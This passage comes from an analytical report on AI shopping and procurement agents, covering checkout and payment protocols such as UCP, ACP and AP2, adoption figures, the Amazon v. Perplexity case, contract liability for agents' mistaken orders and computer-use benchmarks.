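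Stripe processes payments for online businesses, and Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites. Mastercard has its own programme, Agent Pay, for purchases by agents.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the pump maker's agent needs a $180 torque wrench and finds one at an online tool shop that has never dealt with the company. Assume the shop supports the protocol needed at each step.

#### Reading the catalogue

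Under UCP, the shop publishes a file at a fixed address on its website. The file lists the functions the shop's system supports, such as search, carts and checkout, and the payment methods it takes. Each request from the agent points to a similar file for the platform that runs the agent. The shop compares the two files and keeps only the functions that both support in the same version (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). If none are left, the purchase ends. Otherwise the agent finds the wrench and opens a checkout, and the shop returns the price as a whole number of cents, 18000, so that the two computers can't round it differently.

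The requests can travel through MCP or A2A, but neither defines what a cart or a discount is, so the two sides still need UCP or something like it. With ACP, the shop sends the AI company a product feed in advance, according to Worldpay, a payment processor.

The shop, or whoever runs its software, has the most to change at this step, but it does the work only once because each company builds its own side of a shared protocol. Google's engineers point out that fifty AI applications and fifty retailers would otherwise need 2,500 separate connections.

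#### Proving who the agent is

TAP lets the company that runs the agent sign every request with a secret key. The shop checks the signature against a published key to learn which company runs the agent. The agent's developer has to add the signatures, and either the shop or a company that filters its traffic, such as Cloudflare, has to check them.

A valid signature doesn't show that the pump maker sent the agent. Rijo notes a similar limit in UCP's check on a file's origin, which proves who is making a claim but "not that the claim is worth acting on".

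#### Showing that the buyer authorised the purchase

According to AP2's documentation, most payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust. AP2 replaces the click with digitally signed records, known in AP2 as "mandates". "Signed authorisations" is a clearer name here because these records are unrelated to the mandates that Walmart and governments imposed on their partners.

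AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one authorisation for the purchase and another for the payment. When the shop uses AP2 within UCP, the purchase authorisation contains the shop's complete signed offer, and the agent's platform adds its own signature. Neither side can change the price or the terms without invalidating a signature.

If the purchasing manager may be unavailable to approve the final order, the manager signs an open authorisation in advance, for example for one torque wrench at no more than $200 before Friday. The agent signs the final order with its own key, and the companies verifying the purchase check the order against those limits, as the payments company Eco explains in its guide. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry date that still lets the agent finish the job.

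The shop and the agent's platform both have to adapt, because UCP enables the authorisations only if both list them among their functions.

#### Paying

Under ACP, the agent's platform asks a payment processor for a token that stands in for the card. Eco lists the token's limits, including the shop, the maximum amount, the currency and an expiry time. Someone who stole the token for the wrench couldn't use it at another shop or spend more than $180.

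Processors and card networks make most of the changes needed for agent payments, and the shop handles the token much like any other card payment. Visa's tools for agents also let the cardholder set spending caps, choose permitted merchants and require approval for some purchases, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Agent Pay gives registered agents tokens in place of card numbers.

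#### The shop's decision

A seller can still refuse an order, and Worldline, another payment processor, assures sellers that their own servers make the final decision. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* requires a seller offering ACP checkout in ChatGPT to build five functions, which ChatGPT calls as it creates, updates and completes an order.

OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* lists tests for sellers to run before they go live, including an out-of-stock item and a declined card. Sellers must also test what happens when the same request arrives twice, for example after a dropped connection. Their system should recognise the repeated identifier and create only one order. This safeguard would not have helped the Stockholm café's supplier, because the agent placed each repeated order as a new one.

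#### A refund

According to Stripe, ACP lets the shop send the agent updates on shipping, delivery and refunds. If the wrench arrives broken, the shop decides whether to refund the pump maker. If it refuses, the pump maker can dispute the charge through its card issuer and use the signed authorisations as evidence.

A dispute is harder to settle when the manager gave the right instruction and the shop processed the order correctly, but the agent made a mistake. Visa's Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that such disputes might be handled differently than usual, and that Visa was modifying its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems.

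### What became of checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, together with ACP. American users could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through the feature in November (Albu, 2026, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*). Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the feature's removal to 4 March 2026, just over five months after launch.

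Few sellers had joined. The day before the removal, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through any AI tool, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopify had by then connected its software to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, according to TechRound. The number may be low partly because OpenAI admitted only partners it had approved.

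Few customers bought anything through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), OpenAI's staff realised that people were using ChatGPT to research products but not to buy them. Etsy offered millions of items but did not make many sales. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the buy button's conversion rate below 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%.

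Walmart's experience is the most informative, because it had adapted and put a large catalogue on sale. Products that customers could buy inside ChatGPT still converted at about a third of the rate of those that required a click through to Walmart's site. Walmart's Daniel Danker blamed the design, saying that customers had to check out one item at a time and feared that five items would arrive in five boxes. The result is evidence that unconnected sellers were not the only reason for low sales through agents. But the low conversion rate was partly due to the interface, which later versions could fix. UCP, for example, added carts in March 2026.

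Many retailers also didn't want ChatGPT to handle the sale. One executive told Modern Retail that checkout in ChatGPT would need live stock levels, coupons, customer data, loyalty schemes and store pick-up. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser, said a retailer wants to show customers its other products and becomes a supplier of commodities if it can't.

OpenAI and the retailers then moved to apps inside ChatGPT, which give each retailer more control. Walmart's app lets customers log in, use their loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. The Lowe's and Instacart apps send customers to the companies' own websites to pay. Shopifreaks points out that the move to apps shifts the development work to the retailers. Shopify said it would not build an app.

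OpenAI's second attempt relies on the card networks instead. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with Visa that would in principle let agents pay at more than 175 million merchant locations, but The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported no product or launch date yet. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) describes the product that came in November, a virtual wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Users save a card once and then approve each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, and they keep their existing card protections, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

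OpenAI's tools for businesses now mainly help users find companies and products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

### Muse, Dots and the customer's own accounts

OpenAI first offered the wallet through Dots, its personal agents. A personal agent acts through accounts its user already has. Meta launched a competitor, Muse, in September 2026. Users have to trust Muse with their passwords, inbox and payment method (PYMNTS, *Meta's Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout*, 2026). *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it had been downloaded more than 20 million times by the end of November.

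The AI agent Muse opens a shop's ordinary web page, fills the cart, types in the address and pays. The shop doesn't have to build anything, although it can try to block the agent. Manic (2026) tells shop owners in *Agentic Commerce Is Not The Next Voice Shopping* that their shops are "already in by default".

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) compares the two routes. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops, and counts an order only if an agent placed it. In the week of 23 November 2026, these agents placed the most orders on its network:

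| Agent | Share of agents' orders | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | The shop's pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | The shop's pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | ACP |
| Instinct | 6% | The shop's pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | The shop's pages |
| Google | 2% | UCP |

ACP therefore seems to have outlived Instant Checkout, the product it was published with.

The share of agents' orders that went through shops' own pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Orders through the protocols did not fall, because total orders had grown sixteenfold since the start of September. If the week of 7 September was about as busy as the one before it, orders through the protocols grew almost fourfold and those through shops' pages about 85-fold.

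This counts against the claim that agents have to wait for sellers to adapt, at least in shopping. But Muse is free and Meta has promoted it to an enormous audience, so it might have grown as quickly with another checkout method. Forter also has data only from its own customers' shops, and it benefits if shops admit agents and need help telling them from fraudsters.

When an agent uses the customer's own account, the shop may not know that an agent is placing the order, or whether the customer allowed this particular purchase. Banks worry about customers who claim that they never authorised what an agent bought, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*.

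Meta seems to want something better than agents using customers' passwords. Poppy, which it backs with the AI company Sierra, would let a customer give an agent permission either to read an account or to change things in it. Meta and Sierra announced Poppy on 6 October and published a first draft three days later. According to one report listed on poppy.md, Walmart signed up before there was a specification. PACT, which has much the same purpose, appeared on the same day as Poppy, and Poppy's working group now uses it as an input.

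### Announced support and completed sales

Companies have been much quicker to endorse these protocols than to use them. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google launched UCP with five co-developers and more than 20 endorsing companies. Rijo put the number of sites using it by September 2026, eight months after launch, at only 26, about one for each company that had supported it at launch. The number could be much higher if it included every shop on a platform such as Shopify.

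Estimates of how much agents bought over the Black Friday weekend of 2026 vary widely, but all are low. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. *美国黑五消费* (Huxiu, 2026) gives 0.4% of orders, about 25 times as high. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) reports less than 1%.

Stripe recorded $20 million of orders by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe had processed $40 billion over the same days a year earlier, so if its total didn't shrink, agents accounted for at most about 0.05% of the total.

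Huxiu also puts agents at 0.2% of the value of sales, half their share of orders. This is hard to reconcile with Forter's finding that agents' orders averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases, which would make agents' share of value about twice their share of orders. The two percentages may come from different sets of shops, and neither is reliable enough to use in a forecast.

Far more people use AI to decide what to buy than to make the purchase. Manic found that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to decide what to buy. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five began their shopping that week with AI. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American shopping sites from AI services rose by 91% on Cyber Monday. Rijo's *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders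 rise 3.3x* (2026) notes that Shopify told investors orders from AI searches had grown 3.3 times in a year, from a small base it did not quantify. In most of these cases a person still completed the purchase.

Orders by agents have grown from almost nothing, and on Forter's network they were 197 times as numerous as in the 2025 season, when Muse did not exist. Stripe's head of economic research called this "a three-month-old technology" and said its users seemed to be coming back. If agents now place 0.4% of orders, two more fivefold increases would bring them to 10%. Their purchases also suggest where people find them useful. The average order was $509 for travel and $119 for food delivery, and 28% of all agents' orders were over $200.

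### Dealings between firms

These figures come from online shops and a consumer payment service, so they don't measure how far agents have spread in procurement, freight, banking or insurance. A comparable percentage for those sectors would be hard to produce, because an agent that orders by email or over an existing EDI link sends the supplier the same message an employee or an older program would have sent. The supplier may have no way to tell that an agent placed the order.

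#### Procurement

The shopping protocols suit only some of what firms buy. Rijo's list of UCP's functions includes search, carts, discounts, loyalty schemes and split payments, but not requests for quotes, contract prices or 30-day payment terms. Google's May 2026 extensions covered hotels and food delivery. The pump maker's agent could therefore buy its torque wrench through UCP, but would have to order the 2,000 sensors another way.

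For larger purchases, firms have mostly used agents through channels that people can also use. One example is the negotiating software Maersk deployed in 2021. Walmart's Canadian division tried software from the same vendor on about 90 suppliers that year and reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. The suppliers answered through a chat window, so they did not have to build an interface. Like Maersk's carriers, they already did business with the buyer.

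The card networks also have plans for business purchases. Mastercard gives the example of a coffee shop whose agent buys web services and advertising for a product launch, according to Hiru News. Visa and OpenAI told Axios that their system could eventually pay business invoices and let coding agents buy computing power. These plans have been announced but have not yet led to any sales. Computing power is probably the easiest of these for an agent to buy, because the seller already takes cards and delivers through an API.

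#### Logistics

Many freight companies already use electronic data interchange (EDI), and large parcel carriers offer APIs for prices, labels and tracking. An agent can use these without waiting for the carrier to build anything, if its owner has an account.

When customers still use email, the carrier or broker can adapt to them. The American freight broker C.H. Robinson said in 2025 that its AI agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including over a million price quotes. Many of the requests were ordinary emails from customers, who may not have known that software was answering. The count is the company's own and covers tasks rather than completed shipments, but it is far larger than anything the new shopping protocols had produced by then.

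#### Banking

The pump maker relies on banks as suppliers and as issuers of the card its agent uses. Since 2018, EU law has required banks to let licensed payment companies start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. In most cases the customer must also confirm the payment with a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so an agent can prepare the payment but can't finish it alone. Firms can avoid this step if they pay through secure corporate systems that regulators accept, so an agent in a large company's accounts department may face fewer obstacles than a consumer's agent.

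#### Insurance claims

American hospitals already send most medical claims as X12 messages. A hospital's agent can prepare a claim and send it through the same channel without the insurer changing anything. If the insurer asks for more records or refuses to pay, the case usually moves to web portals, letters and phone calls.

Other kinds of insurance have less of this infrastructure. If the sensors arrived damaged, the pump maker's agent would probably fill in a form and attach photographs. It could already do this today, but the insurer would still want to know who is responsible for the statements in the claim.

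Existing channels between firms work fairly well for agents in routine trades with known partners. The new protocols would help most when two firms have not traded before and need to check each other's identity and authority, but their developers have so far concentrated on shops.

### Rival protocols and large intermediaries

A shop that wants to sell through both ChatGPT and Google may need to support ACP and UCP, and perhaps TAP and Poppy. Microsoft also launched its own checkout in January 2026. Many sellers could reasonably wait to see which protocol wins, as buyers of early fax machines and modems did. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants that waiting may be their biggest mistake, because there probably won't be a single winner.

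But the protocols share many backers, so this looks less like a standards war than the list of names suggests. Stripe helped write ACP, endorsed UCP at its launch and joined UCP's governing council in April 2026. Meta joined the same council and backs Poppy, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* names Meta as a co-creator of ACP. Amazon also joined the council, eight months after blocking other AI companies' crawlers. AI also makes it cheaper to support several formats at once.

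Intermediaries may spare most sellers the choice. Adyen, a payment company, offers AI developers a single connection to its merchants. It coordinates stock checks, tax, shipping and payment with the merchants, so the agent's developer never contacts them. Shopify runs shops for millions of businesses, which sold $119 billion of goods through it in the third quarter of 2026. If Shopify supports a protocol, its merchants need to do little programming of their own.

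However, an intermediary can connect shops to AI tools without getting them to sell there. In March 2026, a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, while many others on the platform could have but weren't. Some of those were waiting for OpenAI's approval, and others may have seen too little demand.

Surveys of merchants are inconclusive. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail's Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026) reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify the kinds of agent activity it covers. The article appears to be connected to Visa Acceptance, Visa's business for merchants, which would benefit if merchants spent more on tools for agents, so the finding is weak evidence of how ready sellers are. If it is even roughly right, it also casts doubt on other surveys, because most merchants could not say how much they sell to agents.

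The large intermediaries seem to be the better guide to how sellers will get connected, but neither rival protocols nor a shortage of connections explains why agents buy so little. Muse and Grok don't depend on sellers' protocols. If the protocols were the main obstacle, agents like these should already have a noticeable share of sales. They place most of the orders that come from agents, yet agents of every kind place less than 1% of all orders. Some shops block agents, which lowers the figure, but most shoppers who use AI still choose to make the payment themselves, and a seller can't change that much by adopting another protocol.

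## Law: whether an agent may enter, and whom its contracts bind

An agent such as Muse can shop on a website whose owner has done nothing to prepare for it, unless the owner refuses it access. The law affects how easily an owner can refuse, and it determines who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing.

### How a website refuses an agent

The mildest way for a site to refuse an agent is an entry in robots.txt, a file that lists which programs may read the site's pages. In November 2025 Amazon used it to turn away the program that fetches live pages for ChatGPT's users, Modern Retail (2025) reported. But EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file is not legally binding, so a program can ignore it. The file also identifies programs by name, and Muse gave no name that Amazon could have listed, according to Manic (2026) in *Amazon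 Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

A site can also block agents by technical means. Each request a browser sends includes a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. An agent that sends an ordinary browser's label is harder to spot, though the site can still look for inhumanly regular clicks or ask for a code sent to the customer's phone.

Finally, a site can ban agents in the terms customers accept when they open an account. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have barred "buy-for-me agents" and any process that places orders without human review, unless eBay permits them. Since March, Amazon's terms for sellers have required sellers' agents to identify themselves and to stop if Amazon asks. Such rules can change quickly. In July 2025 Shopify put a notice on its merchants' sites against agents that pay without a final review, but by September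 2026 it was welcoming Muse, according to *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026).

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The browser then contacts Amazon from the user's computer, inside the user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

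Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and allows victims to sue. Perplexity argued that its assistant stands in the user's place, and that because customers may enter their own accounts, they should be able to choose the software that does it for them.

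| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues in San Francisco |
| 9 March 2026 | The district court orders Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts |
| By 17 March | The appeals court pauses the order |
| 4 August | The appeals court cancels the order |
| 18 August | Amazon asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 10 September | The appeals court leaves its August ruling in place |
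| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint |

District judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that the assistant entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The order relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, a customer's permission isn't enough to authorize an agent that the site has banned.

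On appeal, the Ninth Circuit disagreed. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They considered the assistant a tool, and Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's directly, so they concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using such a browser. They noted that the court in the Power Ventures case had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it was allowed to.

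The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). An agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently. The ruling also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of use. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, a data company that persuaded the same appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn pages probably did not violate the CFAA. hiQ later lost on breach of contract and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

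Amazon seems to be taking the same route. Its September complaint relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. New facts about those servers could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on what the servers did.

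If Perplexity isn't responsible for entering, its users may be. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue them instead. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own customers, but it could close their accounts. A firm that runs its own purchasing agent is in a similar position to these users. If a supplier bars the pump maker's agent from its site and the agent enters anyway, the pump maker can't argue that someone else accessed the site.

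The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve anyone's agent. On 20 September, the day before the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Muse's users saw a message about "an unauthorized AI agent". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it could evidently recognise and block Muse without a court order. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too. Since Amazon makes roughly 40% of American online retail sales, its refusal alone closes a large part of the market to the agents it blocks.

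### Why refusing can pay

*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, compares agents that customers bring themselves, which work across many shops, with agents that a platform provides. (Andrey Fradkin, one of the chapter's five economists, works for Amazon.) When customers bring their own agents, the platform saves computing costs and takes on less liability. But it learns less about how customers shop and can't steer them towards the products it prefers. Customers can also leave more easily, because their agents store their preferences and can compare prices elsewhere.

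The platform may lose advertising income too, since Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be much harder to sway with adverts than people are. Suppose a marketplace earns $5 on an average order, plus $4 from sellers who pay for a prominent place in its search results. An agent's order brings in only the $5. If the marketplace blocks agents, some of their users will return and place the order themselves, while the rest will buy elsewhere. Blocking pays if more than 5/9 of them (about 56%) return. A shop that sells no advertising earns $5 either way, so blocking can only reduce its orders.

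This fits the choices companies have made. Amazon has tens of billions of dollars of advertising income and many customers who already pay for its delivery service, so it can expect many of them to return even if it blocks agents. Shopify earns more when its merchants sell more, and few of those merchants sell advertising. The calculation could change if people become so used to agents that they abandon shops that block them. It would also change if agents' developers paid the marketplace. A fee of $4 an order would replace the lost advertising income and remove the marketplace's financial reason to refuse agents.

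Some refusals have ended in this sort of deal. The airline Ryanair fought online travel agents in court for years over their sales of its tickets, then signed agreements with many of them from 2024. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to travel agents and food delivery apps, which the company believes should respect a business's decision not to take part.

Amazon also gives reasons unrelated to advertising. It says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that passwords are kept in secure storage where the agent can't see them. A shop can't easily check this, and it would have to deal with the complaint if a customer's account were misused. These are reasonable grounds for requiring agents to identify themselves and pass a security check, but weaker grounds for a complete ban, since an agent could meet both requirements.

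### The case for letting agents in

Blocking an agent takes a choice away from the customer. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, had filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

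Platforms also have their own shopping agents to protect. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with adverts, according to Law360. Amazon's Buy for Me feature purchases goods from other companies' websites, and in January 2026 several small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out, which is roughly what it asked Meta to let it do, but the shops had to discover the listings before they could do so.

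Competition law gives agents' developers limited help. American law generally allows even a dominant company to choose whom it deals with, and the Supreme Court read the exceptions narrowly in a 2004 case about telephone networks. The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to share a customer's data with any company the customer authorises. An agent could use this data to learn what its user has bought, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the platform to accept the agent's orders.

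European authorities have acted faster over messaging. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp while it investigated. Meta has not publicly complained about Amazon shutting out Meta's own AI. EU law already requires banks to give licensed payment companies access to customers' accounts, so a similar duty for marketplaces is conceivable, though it would probably take years to write and enforce.

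### Whom an agent's contract binds

The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool, and American contract law has treated programs this way for over 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York, which has its own rules. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed to, and a program can also form a contract with a person. Another section attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary counts acts done through a program as the person's own.

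The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more cautious. Under the Act, a contract isn't invalid just because a program helped to form it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable.

Under the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), the parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. However, the other party can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but courts and legislators can copy its rules.

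In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice that its website's chatbot gave about bereavement fares. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use an AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A pump maker is therefore unlikely to get out of a contract by blaming the agent that made it.

The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. If an employee does so, the employer is bound only if it gave the supplier reason to believe that the employee had authority. If the law instead treats the agent as a tool, the order is the buyer's own act, and authority is irrelevant. Suppliers would probably prefer this second approach because they needn't ask what the agent was allowed to do, but it makes deploying an agent riskier for the buyer, who is bound even by orders it didn't authorize.

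### An order for 1,000 sensors instead of 100

Suppose the purchasing manager tells the pump maker's agent to buy 100 sensors at $14.50 each, and it orders 1,000. The bill comes to $14,500 instead of $1,450. Nobody notices until the supplier's confirmation arrives.

If an agent mistakenly orders 1,000 units and that is an ordinary quantity for the supplier, there is probably a contract for all 1,000. American courts sometimes release a party from a contract because of its own mistake, but usually only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The party must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake, and a court might well decide that a company takes on that risk when it lets an agent order unsupervised.

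The pump maker may still owe much less than the extra $13,050. If it cancels 900 sensors before they ship and the supplier resells them at $13, the loss is $1.50 each, or $1,350, plus the cost of reselling. If the supplier has more sensors than customers, it could instead claim its lost profit, which is $3,915 at a 30% margin. The pump maker would be likely to owe the full price only if the sensors were custom-made and nobody else wanted them.

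Now suppose the pump maker has ordered exactly 100 sensors every month for three years. A sales clerk should notice the extra zero, and the pump maker could probably cancel without paying. The UNCITRAL rule would give the same result. But if an AI agent receives the order, somebody has to decide what the supplier "knew". The closest major case is *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in Singapore in 2020. After a fault on a currency exchange, B2C2's program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program, and let the trades stand. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is hard to apply to an AI agent because nobody writes a rule for how the agent will respond to an odd order.

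Under UETA's section on errors, if the two firms agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only the pump maker followed it, the pump maker can cancel an order whose error the procedure would have caught. The section also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program, if the program offered no chance to correct it. If the supplier's automated order form offered no such chance, a manager who typed 1,000 instead of 100 could cancel promptly and return the goods. The wording doesn't give the same right to a company whose agent made the mistake.

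### Unread terms and disputed payments

Under UETA, a contract can be formed without any human reading it, but ordinary law determines the effect of its terms. Courts usually enforce a website's terms if the user had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed agreement. They have yet to settle whether an agent's owner has notice of terms that only the agent saw. A seller could exploit this uncertainty by placing an unusual cancellation fee where agents will process it but people will never look. Consumer law would strike out some such terms, but businesses have less protection. The 20,000-page contract that Bryan imagined could be binding, at least in principle.

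American law caps a credit card holder's liability at $50 when another person uses the card without authority. If an agent is a tool rather than a person, its mistaken purchase looks like the cardholder's own, and the cap may not apply. That reading helped Perplexity but could leave the company's users worse off in a dispute with their bank. If a thief hijacks the agent, the cap should still apply because the thief is a person, though the cardholder might struggle to prove what happened. A business generally bears the loss from an unauthorized bank transfer if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

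Signed authorisations like those in AP2 would catch the order for 1,000 sensors if the manager had set a limit of $2,000, but they would not catch a mistaken order within the limit. The pump maker could try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent, but software contracts commonly cap such claims at roughly what the customer paid for the service.

### Which gaps slow deployment

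Firms that trade regularly can close most of the contract gaps themselves. A supply agreement could make orders from the pump maker's account binding, require a person to confirm anything above 200 units, and allow a day to cancel. EDI trading partner agreements settled similar questions decades ago. A supplier with 300 customers can put the same clauses in its standard terms for opening an account instead of negotiating with each one. Customers with more bargaining power will ask for changes, but most customers will probably accept the standard terms.

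The gaps matter more when the two firms have never dealt with each other and the order is large. A supplier may ask for payment in advance or a call from a manager, which slows the purchase without preventing it. Consumers can't negotiate terms, so they depend on card networks and banks to accept responsibility for agents' mistakes. Agents' orders have grown quickly in 2026 despite uncertainty about whether they will, though this uncertainty may help explain why so many shoppers still make the final payment themselves.

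A platform's refusal to let agents in is a more serious legal obstacle in online shopping, because a private agreement can solve it only if the platform wants one. It should matter less in procurement, because a sensor maker has no advertising business to protect and would lose the order by turning the agent away.

Insurance is harder for two trading partners to arrange between themselves. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If the pump maker's agent chose an unsuitable sensor and a pump injured someone, the supply agreement could settle which firm was responsible, but that firm might not be insured for the claim.

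## Experiments: agents that use systems made for people

An agent that reads web pages, writes emails and makes phone calls can use the channels firms already have for people. If it can do most of its business that way, its owner doesn't have to wait for counterparties to adapt, and the claim that they limit deployment is mostly wrong. In the terms of the earlier theory, the agent brings its own adapter. The strength of this objection depends on how well agents use those channels, how many firms let them, and how much of a transaction they can complete that way.

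### How a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent works through the same screen interface as a person. A program sends the AI model the task and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing "2000". The program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, repeating this until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. Some agents also read the text and buttons from the page's code, which is often more reliable than finding them in a screenshot.

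Even simple tasks take many steps. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models everyday jobs on live websites. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, succeeded, it needed a median of 64 actions. It cost an average of $7.51 per task. The Chinese model GLM-5 cost $0.64 and succeeded almost three-quarters as often. Either cost is trivial for a $29,000 sensor order, but $7.51 is a lot to spend on buying a $10 part.

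Agents can also use the phone. Google's Duplex began booking restaurant tables by voice in 2018, and restaurants only had to answer the phone. A year later, Google told the New York Times that human callers still made about a quarter of the calls and took over about 15% of the rest. Voice models have improved greatly since then.

### Tests of computer use

OSWorld gives a model short tasks on an ordinary desktop. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the grader checks only the final state of the machine, so any route to the right result counts. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by picking the right amount out of messy receipts, tracing the order through an inbox and a bank account, and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through.

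ClawBench sends agents to live sites to buy things, book appointments and submit applications. EverydayBench (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the live web, but its agents produce recommendations, plans and files instead of placing orders.

| Test | Tasks | Where the agent works | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Verified version) | 361 | A desktop | 83.5% (Claude Opus 4.8, by June 2026) |
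| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | A desktop and 31 websites run by the testers | 32.0% completed in full (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| ClawBench | 153 | 144 live websites | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, April 2026) |
| EverydayBench | 77 | The live web | 54.55% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, November 2026) |

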